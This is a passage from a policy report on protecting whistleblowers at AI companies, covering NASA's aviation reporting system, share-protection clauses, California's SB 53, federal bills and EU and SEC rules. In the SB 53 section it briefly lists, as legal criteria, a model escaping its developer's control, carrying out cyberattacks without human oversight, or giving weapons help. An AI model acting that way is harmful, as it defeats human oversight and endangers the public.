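Participants in these experiments were not risking their careers. Most of the experiments measured what people said they would do, and the earlier figures on intended and actual reporting give little reason to trust such answers. Only one of the studies Barros reviewed measured whistleblowing by lawsuits that people had actually filed.

*Influences on Students' Decisions to Report Cheating* measured real reporting in a laboratory. Anonymity made no significant difference, but students reported more when their reward depended on the group's test scores instead of their own, presumably because cheating by others hurt them more under that system. The result on anonymity is a poor guide to a workplace, since a student who reports a stranger in a laboratory has little to fear.

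The experiments are more useful for finding ways a policy might fail than for predicting how many more reports it would bring. An AI company could run a better test by showing each employee one of two versions of its hotline page at random and counting how many people in each group then ask for advice or file a report. It would need to record only the totals, not who saw which page. With about 50 reports a year, though, it could detect only a very large difference.

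### How pilots came to trust a reporting system

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

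In 1968 the FAA began giving immunity to pilots who reported near-collisions, but it ended the policy in 1971 because it had the data it needed. In April 1975 it announced a broader programme, with immunity for most unintentional violations. The pilots' union was sceptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports, according to the official chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a post on an aviation blog. The union objected that the FAA, which could take away a pilot's licence, would be reading the reports.

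The FAA relented and handed the reports to NASA, which had expertise in human error and no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA has since acknowledged that its enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the programme.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

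1. A pilot who has, say, flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA an account of what happened. The form includes a strip with her name and contact details.
2. A NASA analyst reads the report and can contact her with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to her and keeps no copy. It also deletes details from the report that could identify her or anyone else involved.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still find that she broke the rules. But if she produces the stamped strip, it won't fine her or suspend her licence.

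The waiver in the last step applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years, and must have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of when she should have noticed it.

A pilot's report to NASA starts out confidential and becomes anonymous once NASA returns the identification strip. From then on, she holds the only proof that she made it. FAA regulations also bar the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except in cases of crimes and accidents. Pilots don't have to trust the FAA's good intentions, because the agency never gets the information it would need to punish them.

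Pilots can also judge the program by its long record. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports, and the FAA states that nobody has breached their confidentiality under NASA's management. A breach would be hard to conceal, since a punished pilot would know what she had told NASA and would have good reason to complain.

Reports grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the February reports, and flight attendants sent 1,302. NASA issued 36 safety alerts that month. Some of the volume reflects self-interest, because a pilot who suspects she has broken a rule has good reason to file a report that might save her licence.

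### What AI companies could copy

The aviation system was not built for cases like the engineer's, and NASA (2017) states that the system is not meant for whistleblowing. NASA doesn't verify the reports, and after it returns the strip, it can't easily ask the reporter more questions. It forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached. The waiver would not cover a manager who deliberately skipped a required inspection.

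Immunity is also most valuable to people who made a mistake. In the missing-test case, that might be the colleague who forgot to run the test. If he could admit it within ten days without being disciplined, the company might learn of the gap before the engineer had to decide whether to report it. The engineer would need protection as a witness rather than immunity.

An AI company could copy the immunity on its own by promising in writing not to discipline staff for honest safety mistakes that they report promptly. A neutral recipient is harder to copy, because NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, while a few companies employ nearly everyone who does this work. If a report describes a failed test on an unusual model, removing the names may not even hide which company it came from. A shared system could still work for common problems, such as flaws in a widely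 used test, where a warning from one company would help the others.

### Contract terms that protect shares

The engineer worries most about losing $2 million in shares. Her employment contract could let her keep some or all of them if the company dismisses her within two years of a good-faith report, unless an independent arbitrator finds that it would have dismissed her anyway. The table uses her starting beliefs, with a 10% chance of dismissal and an expected gain of $90,000 from reporting, and assumes that the arbitrator would side with her.

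| Share of her stock protected | Loss if dismissed | Expected cost of reporting | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | $210,000 | No |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | $110,000 | No |
| 60% | $800,000 | $90,000 | Undecided |
| 80% | $400,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

With 80% protection, she would report even if her opinion of the company hadn't changed. The clause should also improve her opinion, because it would cost a vindictive company more than a fair one. If a vindictive company dismisses 30% of the people who report, full protection for someone like her would cost it up to $600,000 per report on average. A fair company that dismisses 5% would pay at most $100,000, and less if the arbitrator upheld some of the dismissals.

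Suppose half of fair companies would sign such a clause, but only a tenth of vindictive ones would. If her company signed, she would lower her estimate of the chance that it is vindictive from 20% to about 5%, and her estimate of the risk of dismissal from 10% to about 6%. Protecting half of her shares would then be enough.

The clause is probably the strongest measure here, because it works even for employees who don't trust the company. Staff at privately owned companies often need the company's permission to sell shares, so the clause should guarantee that people who file reports get the same chances to sell as everyone else. It should also cover anonymous reporters who can later prove that they wrote a report. It doesn't prevent milder punishments, such as dull assignments.

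### Publishing what happened to reporters

The most useful figure a company could publish is the percentage of employees who filed reports under their own names and were still working there two years later, compared with the percentage for colleagues who had similar jobs and similar performance ratings before the reports. An outside auditor should check the figures so that employees don't have to take the company's word for them.

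The engineer would want to see around 75 named reports without a dismissal before feeling fairly sure that the risk was below 4%, her tipping point. If the true risk were 4%, there would still be about a 5% chance that a company had dismissed none of the 75 reporters. A company with 5,000 staff might get 22 named reports a year, so collecting enough cases would take more than three years. Most of those reports would also be about workplace conduct, and she might reasonably wonder whether the company is as tolerant of someone who delays a launch.

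### Thanks and bonuses

A private thank-you from a senior executive costs nothing and shows the reporter that someone read her report, but her colleagues won't know about it unless she tells them. Public thanks reach everyone but identify her, so the company should first ask her permission in a way that makes it easy to refuse.

A bonus of $5,000 would barely reduce the engineer's $120,000 shortfall. It would mainly signal that the company wants reports, and Guthrie and Taylor's results suggest that employees will believe that signal only if they already feel fairly safe. Paying an anonymous reporter is also awkward, because payroll needs a name. A team bonus for finding safety problems before a launch would avoid this and give colleagues a reason to be grateful to whoever spoke up. The company would have to pay it even when the problem delayed the launch.

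A company that offers money for reports should also explain why reporting matters. *An Investigation of the Influence of Guilt, Awards, and a Moral Message*, a study of tax fraud reporting, found that people were most likely to report when a cash award was combined with a moral appeal.

### Promoting people who reported

Promoting an employee who reported a problem is persuasive because colleagues can see it and it gives the reporter more power. If someone whose report stopped a launch now runs the testing team, new staff will hear about it even if the compliance department never mentions it.

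A company could stage a single promotion, however, by promoting one popular critic while pushing out five others. It would be harder to fake a comparison of promotion rates between all named reporters and similar colleagues, though most AI companies would have very few reporters to compare. The comparison could also mislead, because reporters may be unusually conscientious people who would have done well anyway. A company should never promote someone *because* she reported, since others may then suspect that people file reports to get ahead. To make sure the report doesn't count against her, the company can have someone outside her management chain check her performance reviews for the next two years.

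### Outside review of dismissals

When a company decides to dismiss someone who recently reported a concern, it could ask an outsider to review the decision before it becomes final. During the review, the company would keep paying the employee but could cut off her access to its systems in case she might take secrets with her.

The reviewer's most important question is how the company treated other people who did the same thing. In a case like Bado's, the reviewer would ask how many equally late employees had kept their jobs. In a dispute over leaks, like the one at OpenAI in October 2026, the reviewer could read the confidential evidence and publish only a conclusion. Colleagues would then have more than two conflicting accounts to judge by, and the company wouldn't have to reveal what had leaked.

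The independent directors should choose the reviewer for a fixed term, so that the reviewer doesn't lose the job over an unwelcome finding. Staff may still hold back when they talk to a reviewer their employer pays. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship as a risk of outside reviews of safety frameworks, but they also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers.

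This measure is slower than share protection, and narrower because it covers only dismissals. The two work well together because the reviewer's findings could go to the arbitrator who decides about the shares.

### Would rewards attract opportunists?

Barros cites research suggesting that rewards increase the number of false complaints and can harm relations between colleagues. Large rewards may also make managers more secretive. In a model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan, described in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, excessive incentives damage communication between managers and employees, so serious problems can go unresolved.

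These are good reasons to keep bonuses small and to discipline people who knowingly lie, but weaker reasons to worry about trivial reports. Research discussed in UNSW BusinessThink's *Why come forward with information on a fraud?* suggests that incentives may encourage people to report less serious matters, but in safety work these may be the first sign of a worse problem. NASA's staff read thousands of reports a month to find a few dozen that warrant an alert. An AI company that receives 50 reports a year has time to read some that turn out to be minor.

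### Would protection shield poor performers?

Protecting reporters' shares creates a stronger temptation to misuse reporting than a bonus does. An employee who expects to lose their job next month could file a safety report and gain a claim to shares worth millions. Managers might then be afraid to dismiss anyone who has ever filed a report.

US airlines face a similar problem in the reporting programmes they run alongside NASA's. Corporate Compliance Insights quotes the FAA's rule that an airline generally can't use an employee's report to start or support discipline. The airline can still discipline the employee using other evidence, so a pilot who reports a mistake isn't protected against a separate complaint that she keeps missing her training.

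An AI company could apply the same rule and give the most weight to evidence that predates the report. If a manager had recorded missed deadlines for six months before the employee filed the report, an arbitrator could easily uphold the dismissal. If the first criticism appeared a week after the report, the company would need a much better explanation. Managers who keep honest performance records would have little to fear, but many managers don't write down criticism until they have decided to dismiss someone.

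## What does the law require of AI companies, and whom does it protect?

A company can choose whether to protect the shares of an employee who reports a concern, and whether to let an outsider review dismissals. The law requires some other measures and lets some employees sue if their employer punishes them for reporting. Whether an employee can sue depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells.

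### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, added a whistleblower section to the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces. The section protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but an engineer who maintains the computing cluster and happens to notice from its logs that a test is missing might not. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

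The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's safety rules, for example by ignoring its own safety framework, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

The second option is narrower than it sounds. Besides passing the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the danger must arise in one of three ways:

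- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical model that, with a little prompting, gives terrorists very effective guidance on conventional explosives. Conventional explosives aren't on SB 53's list, so a warning about that model probably wouldn't meet the danger test, no matter how many people the explosives might kill.

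SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect reports to journalists, non-profits or outside evaluators such as METR. SB 53 wouldn't protect an OpenAI employee who gave an evaluator confidential information without permission, even if the information was about safety.

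### The channel SB 53 requires

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give covered employees a "reasonable" internal process for anonymous reports. They must also send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. A company can't easily update an anonymous reporter without a mailbox or something similar, so in practice the rule seems to require a two-way channel.

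SB 53 requires companies to show officers and directors the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses. This would stop a chief executive from receiving a complaint about himself through the quarterly updates. But the law doesn't specify who investigates, and at Enron a warning failed because the chairman chose the investigators.

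All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must tell covered employees about their rights. They can either display a permanent notice at work and send equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or write to every covered employee once a year and get an acknowledgement.

The $1 million penalty in SB 53 applies when a company violates its own safety framework, makes false statements about safety or fails to report an incident, but not when it fails to set up the anonymous channel or punishes someone for using it. For those last two violations, the statute relies mainly on lawsuits by employees.

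An employee who prefers to report outside the company can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but it lets the Attorney General share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals each year, which should give AI company staff their first official figures on how often colleagues report.

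### What happens if she sues

A dismissed employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, even if it wasn't the only or main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a company would have dismissed a whistleblower anyway for copying files. The company would win on that point under the usual civil standard, "more likely than not", but should lose under the "clear and convincing" standard.

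She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could keep her in her job while the case continues. She only needs to show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct, so the two sides would probably argue about whether it was related. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

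### The older law that covers everyone else

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects many more people than SB 53. It covers any public- or private-sector employee who has reason to believe the employer is breaking a law or regulation, as the California Department of Industrial Relations explains in its notice to workers. The employee can report the suspected violation to a government agency, a boss or a colleague with authority to investigate.

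Smith (2026), a lawyer, notes that since 2014 the section has expressly protected internal reports and reports made as part of someone's job. Without the second protection, an employer might argue that safety staff who reported a problem were only doing their work and so weren't protected.

The main weakness of section 1102.5 is that it protects only reports of a suspected violation of law. SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own framework, so an employee in any department can report a breach of the framework and rely on section 1102.5. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for staff who aren't "covered employees". Its narrow definition of that term therefore matters mostly when an employee reports a danger that doesn't involve a broken rule.

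Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes she has reported or may report, which helps an anonymous reporter whose manager has only guessed who she is. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that the section protects people who report a violation to someone who already knows about it. The case concerned a bartender who had complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages. An engineer who reports a skipped test to the manager who skipped it is in a similar position.

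Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that California also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer can rebut the presumption with a legitimate reason, or avoid it by waiting until the 90 days have passed.

### When a stricter promise creates more risk

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned against protecting employees only when they report a breach of company policy, because that would discourage companies from adopting strict policies. California's law isn't limited to such reports, but each specific promise in a safety framework still creates some legal risk for the company.

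A company that promises to run a biological weapons test before every launch commits a violation if it skips one, but an employee will have more trouble showing that anyone broke the law if the company promised only "appropriate testing". Under AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large developer must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This is a partial safeguard because it lets outsiders see when a company has weakened a promise.

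A developer that learns to do more with less computing power could also build a dangerous model below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. The framework rules wouldn't apply to that model, but the danger test would, because the whistleblower section also covers a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models. Only covered employees can use that test.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section. Staff there can instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It protects reports of suspected lawbreaking and of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no law was broken. An employee must try to tell her employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger.

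Illinois has passed an AI safety law, SB 315, but a broader general statute also covers employees there. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the general statute protects anyone who believes in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. An employee worried about a danger that is serious but legal and not catastrophic therefore has more protection in New York and Illinois than in California, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

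### Federal law today

No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has usually protected them one industry at a time, starting with fields such as nuclear energy in 1978, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recounts. The law protects railway workers who report a hazardous safety condition, even if nobody broke a rule. AI workers have no equivalent protection, so they have to fit their concerns into laws written for other purposes.

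Securities law is often the best fit. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who tell the SEC about possible violations, which could include an AI company misleading investors about its technology. But employees must report to the SEC itself to be protected from retaliation under the act. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected violations to senior management and lost his job before telling the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation didn't protect him.

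The ruling gives employees a reason to report outside the company early, though most employers want them to report internally first. An employee who wants to give her company a chance to fix the problem can report to the SEC and the company on the same day.

The SEC also bars companies from impeding reports to it, and it has enforced this rule against private companies. In 2023, for example, it fined the energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 because its exit agreements required departing staff to give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI's critics made a similar allegation against the company the following year.

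The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law from 2016, gives employees immunity when they disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who suspects a violation could therefore describe a confidential test to her lawyer. The immunity doesn't stop her employer from dismissing her or excuse breaking into files she has no right to see.

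### What changes when a company lists its shares

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the law behind corporate hotlines, protects people who report internally, including to a supervisor. It covers staff of listed companies who report shareholder fraud, breaches of SEC rules or some other kinds of fraud. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that staff of listed companies with AI products may qualify. Staff at Google and Meta can already use the law. Staff at a private AI company generally gain this protection once its shares are registered with the SEC, not when it first files for a listing.

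If an AI company went public, a false safety summary would also be more likely to count as a securities matter, because shareholders may have relied on it. To be protected, an employee would still need to reasonably believe that the company had misled investors, since a dangerous model is not in itself a fraud on shareholders.

*Murray v. UBS* concerned what a dismissed whistleblower must prove under Sarbanes-Oxley. Trevor Murray wrote research for the bank UBS on bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and SEC rules required that research to reflect his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him in February 2012. In 2017 a jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the jury hadn't been told that he must prove UBS meant to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he didn't have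 to prove this, only that his complaint had contributed to the dismissal.

That makes cases much easier to win, because managers rarely write down that they want revenge. It hasn't yet helped Murray much, because in February 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again, this time over how the trial judge had explained "contributing factor" to the jury.

Gaps in a statute's wording can also defeat many employees' claims. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators' complaint that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress closed that gap in 2010, eight years after passing the law.

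### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill in May 2025 to give AI workers their own federal protection. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), numbered S.1792, covers current and former employees and contractors. They could report three kinds of problems:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
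- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

The worker could report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. If the employer retaliated, she could get her job back, along with double back pay and damages. No contract could remove these rights or force her into private arbitration before she sought relief.

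The danger standard is the most important part of the bill. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law protecting federal employees has used it for decades, and that courts haven't required a looming catastrophe. They consider a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected her at all. Under S.1792, she would have a good case if she could show that the danger was specific and that OpenAI hadn't responded properly.

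S.1792 gives an employee up to six years to go to court in some circumstances, but she first has to complain to the Department of Labor and wait 180 days without a final decision. For that complaint, the bill borrows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to file. Unless Congress adds a separate deadline, an employee who spends four months looking for a lawyer before filing could lose her claim.

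### What critics would change

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but propose many amendments. The first would delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. No comparable federal law contains these words, which would require an employee to prove both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could point to almost any response, such as a meeting or a new filter, and argue that it was appropriate.

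S.1792 also leaves out violations of state law, although the states have passed most of the rules on AI safety. For example, a company that breaks its own safety framework violates a California statute, but the bill would protect someone who reported the breach only if it also violated federal law or created a substantial and specific danger.

Outside evaluators may have no protection either. A researcher at a non-profit that tests a company's models may discover that the company is misreporting the results, but she isn't the company's employee or contractor. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to anyone who gets access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

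Double back pay may also fall well short of what an AI employee loses. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If the engineer in the skipped-test example earns $280,000 a year in cash and spends two years out of work, double back pay would be $1.12 million. Half of that would replace her lost salary, leaving $560,000 to offset $2 million in lost shares. A court might award her the shares as damages, but the case law is unsettled, and Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

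Gitau and colleagues also want protection for staff on work visas, injunctions like California's, fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, and a right to go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The fines and the right to go public would probably be the hardest to pass. Of the two, only the right to go public would depart significantly from US practice, as Gitau and colleagues acknowledge.

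S.1792 also lacks a designated government office or hotline for AI reports, which the Institute for Law & AI recommends. Without one, an employee could take details of a dangerous model to any member of Congress, whose staff might not know how to act on the information or keep it secure.

### The case against a broad law

Employers have reasons to want limits, since a law that protected every disclosure about AI could let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its engineers. S.1792 avoids much of this risk by protecting only reports made inside the company or to government. The proposed right to go public would bring the risk back, and excluding classified information, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, wouldn't protect most trade secrets.

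The words that Gitau and colleagues want to delete could also be defended. Staff at an AI company identify serious dangers all the time, because safety testing is meant to find them. A company might reasonably object if an employee could take each one to Congress while colleagues were still fixing it. But S.1792 only forbids the company from punishing that employee, and the company could explain to Congress what it was doing about the danger.

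Another objection is that the bill covers far more than frontier developers. Its definition of AI includes most software that learns from data, and it applies to almost any employer. A retailer could face a claim about its stock-ordering system, though the employee would need to have reported a violation of federal law, a security weakness in advanced AI or a substantial danger. Bullock and Arnold argue that the burden is light because a company can comply by not retaliating. They understate the cost of defending weak claims, but few employers outside the AI industry are likely to face many.

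### Where the bill stands

Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial resistance from industry to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in mid-2025. That June, 22 groups backed the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September, Grassley tried to pass S.1792 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

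Congress could also weaken the protection employees already have. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House package that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years, with an option to renew. The office of one of the package's sponsors said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In September, a sponsor hoped the House could vote on a combined bill in December.

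If California's framework rules disappeared, ignoring a safety framework might no longer break any law, in which case section 1102.5 would stop protecting employees who reported it. The House package includes replacement duties, such as written plans for severe risks and outside verification. If breaking those plans violated federal law, section 1102.5 would apply again. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and its coalition partners therefore asked Congress to add S.1792 to state protections rather than replace them. They also pointed out that a whistleblower law achieves little if there are few AI laws to break.

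### Europe

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive goes further than US law in several ways. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel that meets the directive's seven-day and three-month deadlines. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who help someone report. If someone shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the two are connected, and the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

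A worker can go to a public authority without reporting internally first. She can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. Each country decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports, but a person who reports anonymously and is later identified still qualifies for protection.

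The directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain areas, such as product safety and privacy. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A company that skips a test for biological weapons risks could well breach that duty, at least if it sells the model in the EU.

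The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, more than eight months before Article 87 took effect. People who work with an AI developer can write in any official EU language, attach files and exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox. An engineer in California can use the tool too, but if her American employer fires her for reporting, she can't expect a court in an EU country to get her job back.

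EU countries had to put the directive into their own laws by December 2021, and many were late. In March 2025 the EU's top court ordered five countries to pay penalties for missing the deadline, including €34 million from Germany. Britain has left the EU, so staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters rely on a 1998 British law that protects workers who report lawbreaking or danger to anyone's health or safety.

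### Whom can the engineer safely tell?

Suppose the engineer who can't find the biological weapons test works in California for a large developer, and the company's framework required the test for this model. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company skipped it, even if she turns out to be wrong. A safety summary that lists the test without results, together with the lack of any trace of it in the logs, should be enough. The table compares her protection under California and federal law with that of a colleague in the company's Paris office, assuming that the skipped test also breached the AI Act.

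| Whom she tells | California law | US federal law | EU law, for the Paris colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager or the compliance team | Yes | Only at a listed company, if she reasonably suspects fraud on shareholders or a similar violation | Yes |
| California Attorney General | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a securities violation | Probably not |
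| A member of Congress | Unclear | Only at a listed company, for the same kinds of fraud | Probably not |
| EU AI Office | Unclear | No | Yes |
| METR or another non-profit | No | No | Generally no |
| A journalist | No | No | Only if the conditions for going public are met |

Her safest first step is to report a suspected violation of SB 53 in writing to compliance or the Attorney General. If she only asks the head of testing where the results are, the company could later argue that her question wasn't a report, so she would be wise to ask by email and keep a record of the date.

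She would have much less protection if the framework hadn't required the test and the company had been honest about skipping it. Section 1102.5 wouldn't apply, because no law would have been broken. Under SB 53 she would have to be a covered employee and have reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic danger. Reasonable cause might be harder to show without the test.

### What the protection is worth to her

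An employee with a legal right to compensation can wait years for any money. The appeals court threw out Murray's verdict for the second time 13 years after he lost his job. The trial court had also awarded about $1.8 million for his lawyers, roughly twice what the jury had awarded him. An employee whose lawyer works for a share of the award may have to give up a third or more of it.

Her claim may never reach a public court. Many US employment contracts require private arbitration of disputes. Federal law generally allows this for claims under state statutes such as SB 53, but Sarbanes-Oxley bans such requirements for its own claims. If she won in arbitration and the result stayed private, her colleagues wouldn't learn that the law had protected her.

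The law can help an employee before any dispute by making her employer less willing to dismiss her. In the earlier example, a report under her own name is worth $90,000 to her, and she sees a 10% chance of losing $2 million in shares. Suppose, for illustration, that a lawsuit would give her a 40% chance of recovering the full $2 million, and that her employer's fear of being sued would halve the chance of dismissal.

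| What the law does | Chance of dismissal | Average loss if dismissed | Expected cost of reporting | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $2,000,000 | $210,000 | No |
| Gives her a 40% chance of compensation | 10% | $1,200,000 | $130,000 | No |
| Halves the chance of dismissal | 5% | $2,000,000 | $110,000 | No |
| Both | 5% | $1,200,000 | $70,000 | Yes |

The table leaves out the years of waiting and the lawyer's share. If those cut the value of a win from $2 million to $1 million, her average loss would be $1.6 million and her expected cost would be $90,000, the same amount the report is worth to her.

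## Do cash rewards from regulators bring out more and better reports?

In that calculation, the engineer's expected gain and expected cost were both $90,000, so even a small cash reward should persuade her to report. Several US agencies already pay for information about lawbreaking. The SEC runs the best-known programme, and in 2023 it awarded one whistleblower $279 million. None of these programmes pays for AI safety reports as such. Critics have also long argued that money attracts the wrong people.

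### How the SEC pays for a tip

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Anyone can send the SEC a tip about a possible violation of securities law. Someone who wants to stay anonymous has to send the tip through a lawyer, and she must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the conditions for an award. A whistleblower must offer information from her own knowledge or analysis before the SEC asks her about the subject, and the information must lead to a successful case in which the penalties and repaid profits exceed $1 million. She then gets between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects, which means she gets nothing if it collects nothing. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower had identified witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas, but there was no money to share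 when the SEC made the award.

The SEC pays a higher percentage for important information and for helping its investigators. It pays less to people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. If neither applies and the largest possible award is no more than $5 million, the SEC normally pays the full 30%. Awards come from a fund financed by penalties, so they don't reduce what cheated investors get back.

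A whistleblower doesn't have to report internally first, but the SEC may pay her more if she does. If she goes to the SEC within 120 days of telling her company, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day she told the company, so a tip someone else sends in the meantime doesn't count as earlier than hers. The Digital Realty ruling gives her a reason to go to the SEC first, because Dodd-Frank protects her from retaliation only after she has told the SEC.

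People whose main job is compliance or internal audit generally have to wait 120 days after reporting internally before they can qualify for an award, unless waiting would seriously harm investors. An AI company might argue that staff who check whether it follows its safety framework belong in this group.

The SEC's rule against impeding tips also covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* reports a record 11 cases under this rule in fiscal 2024. Seven listed companies settled over agreements that made staff give up their right to a whistleblower award.

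### How many people get paid?

The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September. The table's figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), its 2025 report, and Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | 24,980 | about 27,000 | about 26,000 |
| People awarded money | 47 | 48 | 65 |
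| Total awards | over $255 million | over $60 million | over $158 million |
| Average award | $5.4 million | $1.3 million | $2.4 million |
| SEC enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |

The total number of tips is misleading because two people sent more than 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without their tips, the total rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000. Whistleblowers' lawyers say AI is producing a surge of tips, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026).

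This table can't be used to calculate a tipster's chance of an award, because the SEC usually pays years after a tip and some people send many tips. The chance is clearly low, though, since people can claim an award only after the SEC has won a case, and only about one in seven claimants succeeded in fiscal 2025, when the SEC made awards to 48 people and turned down 275.

Payment is also unpredictable. The SEC refused all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*), but it had made awards to 65 people by the end of the year. Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has become stingier, though it still strongly supports the programme (*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026).

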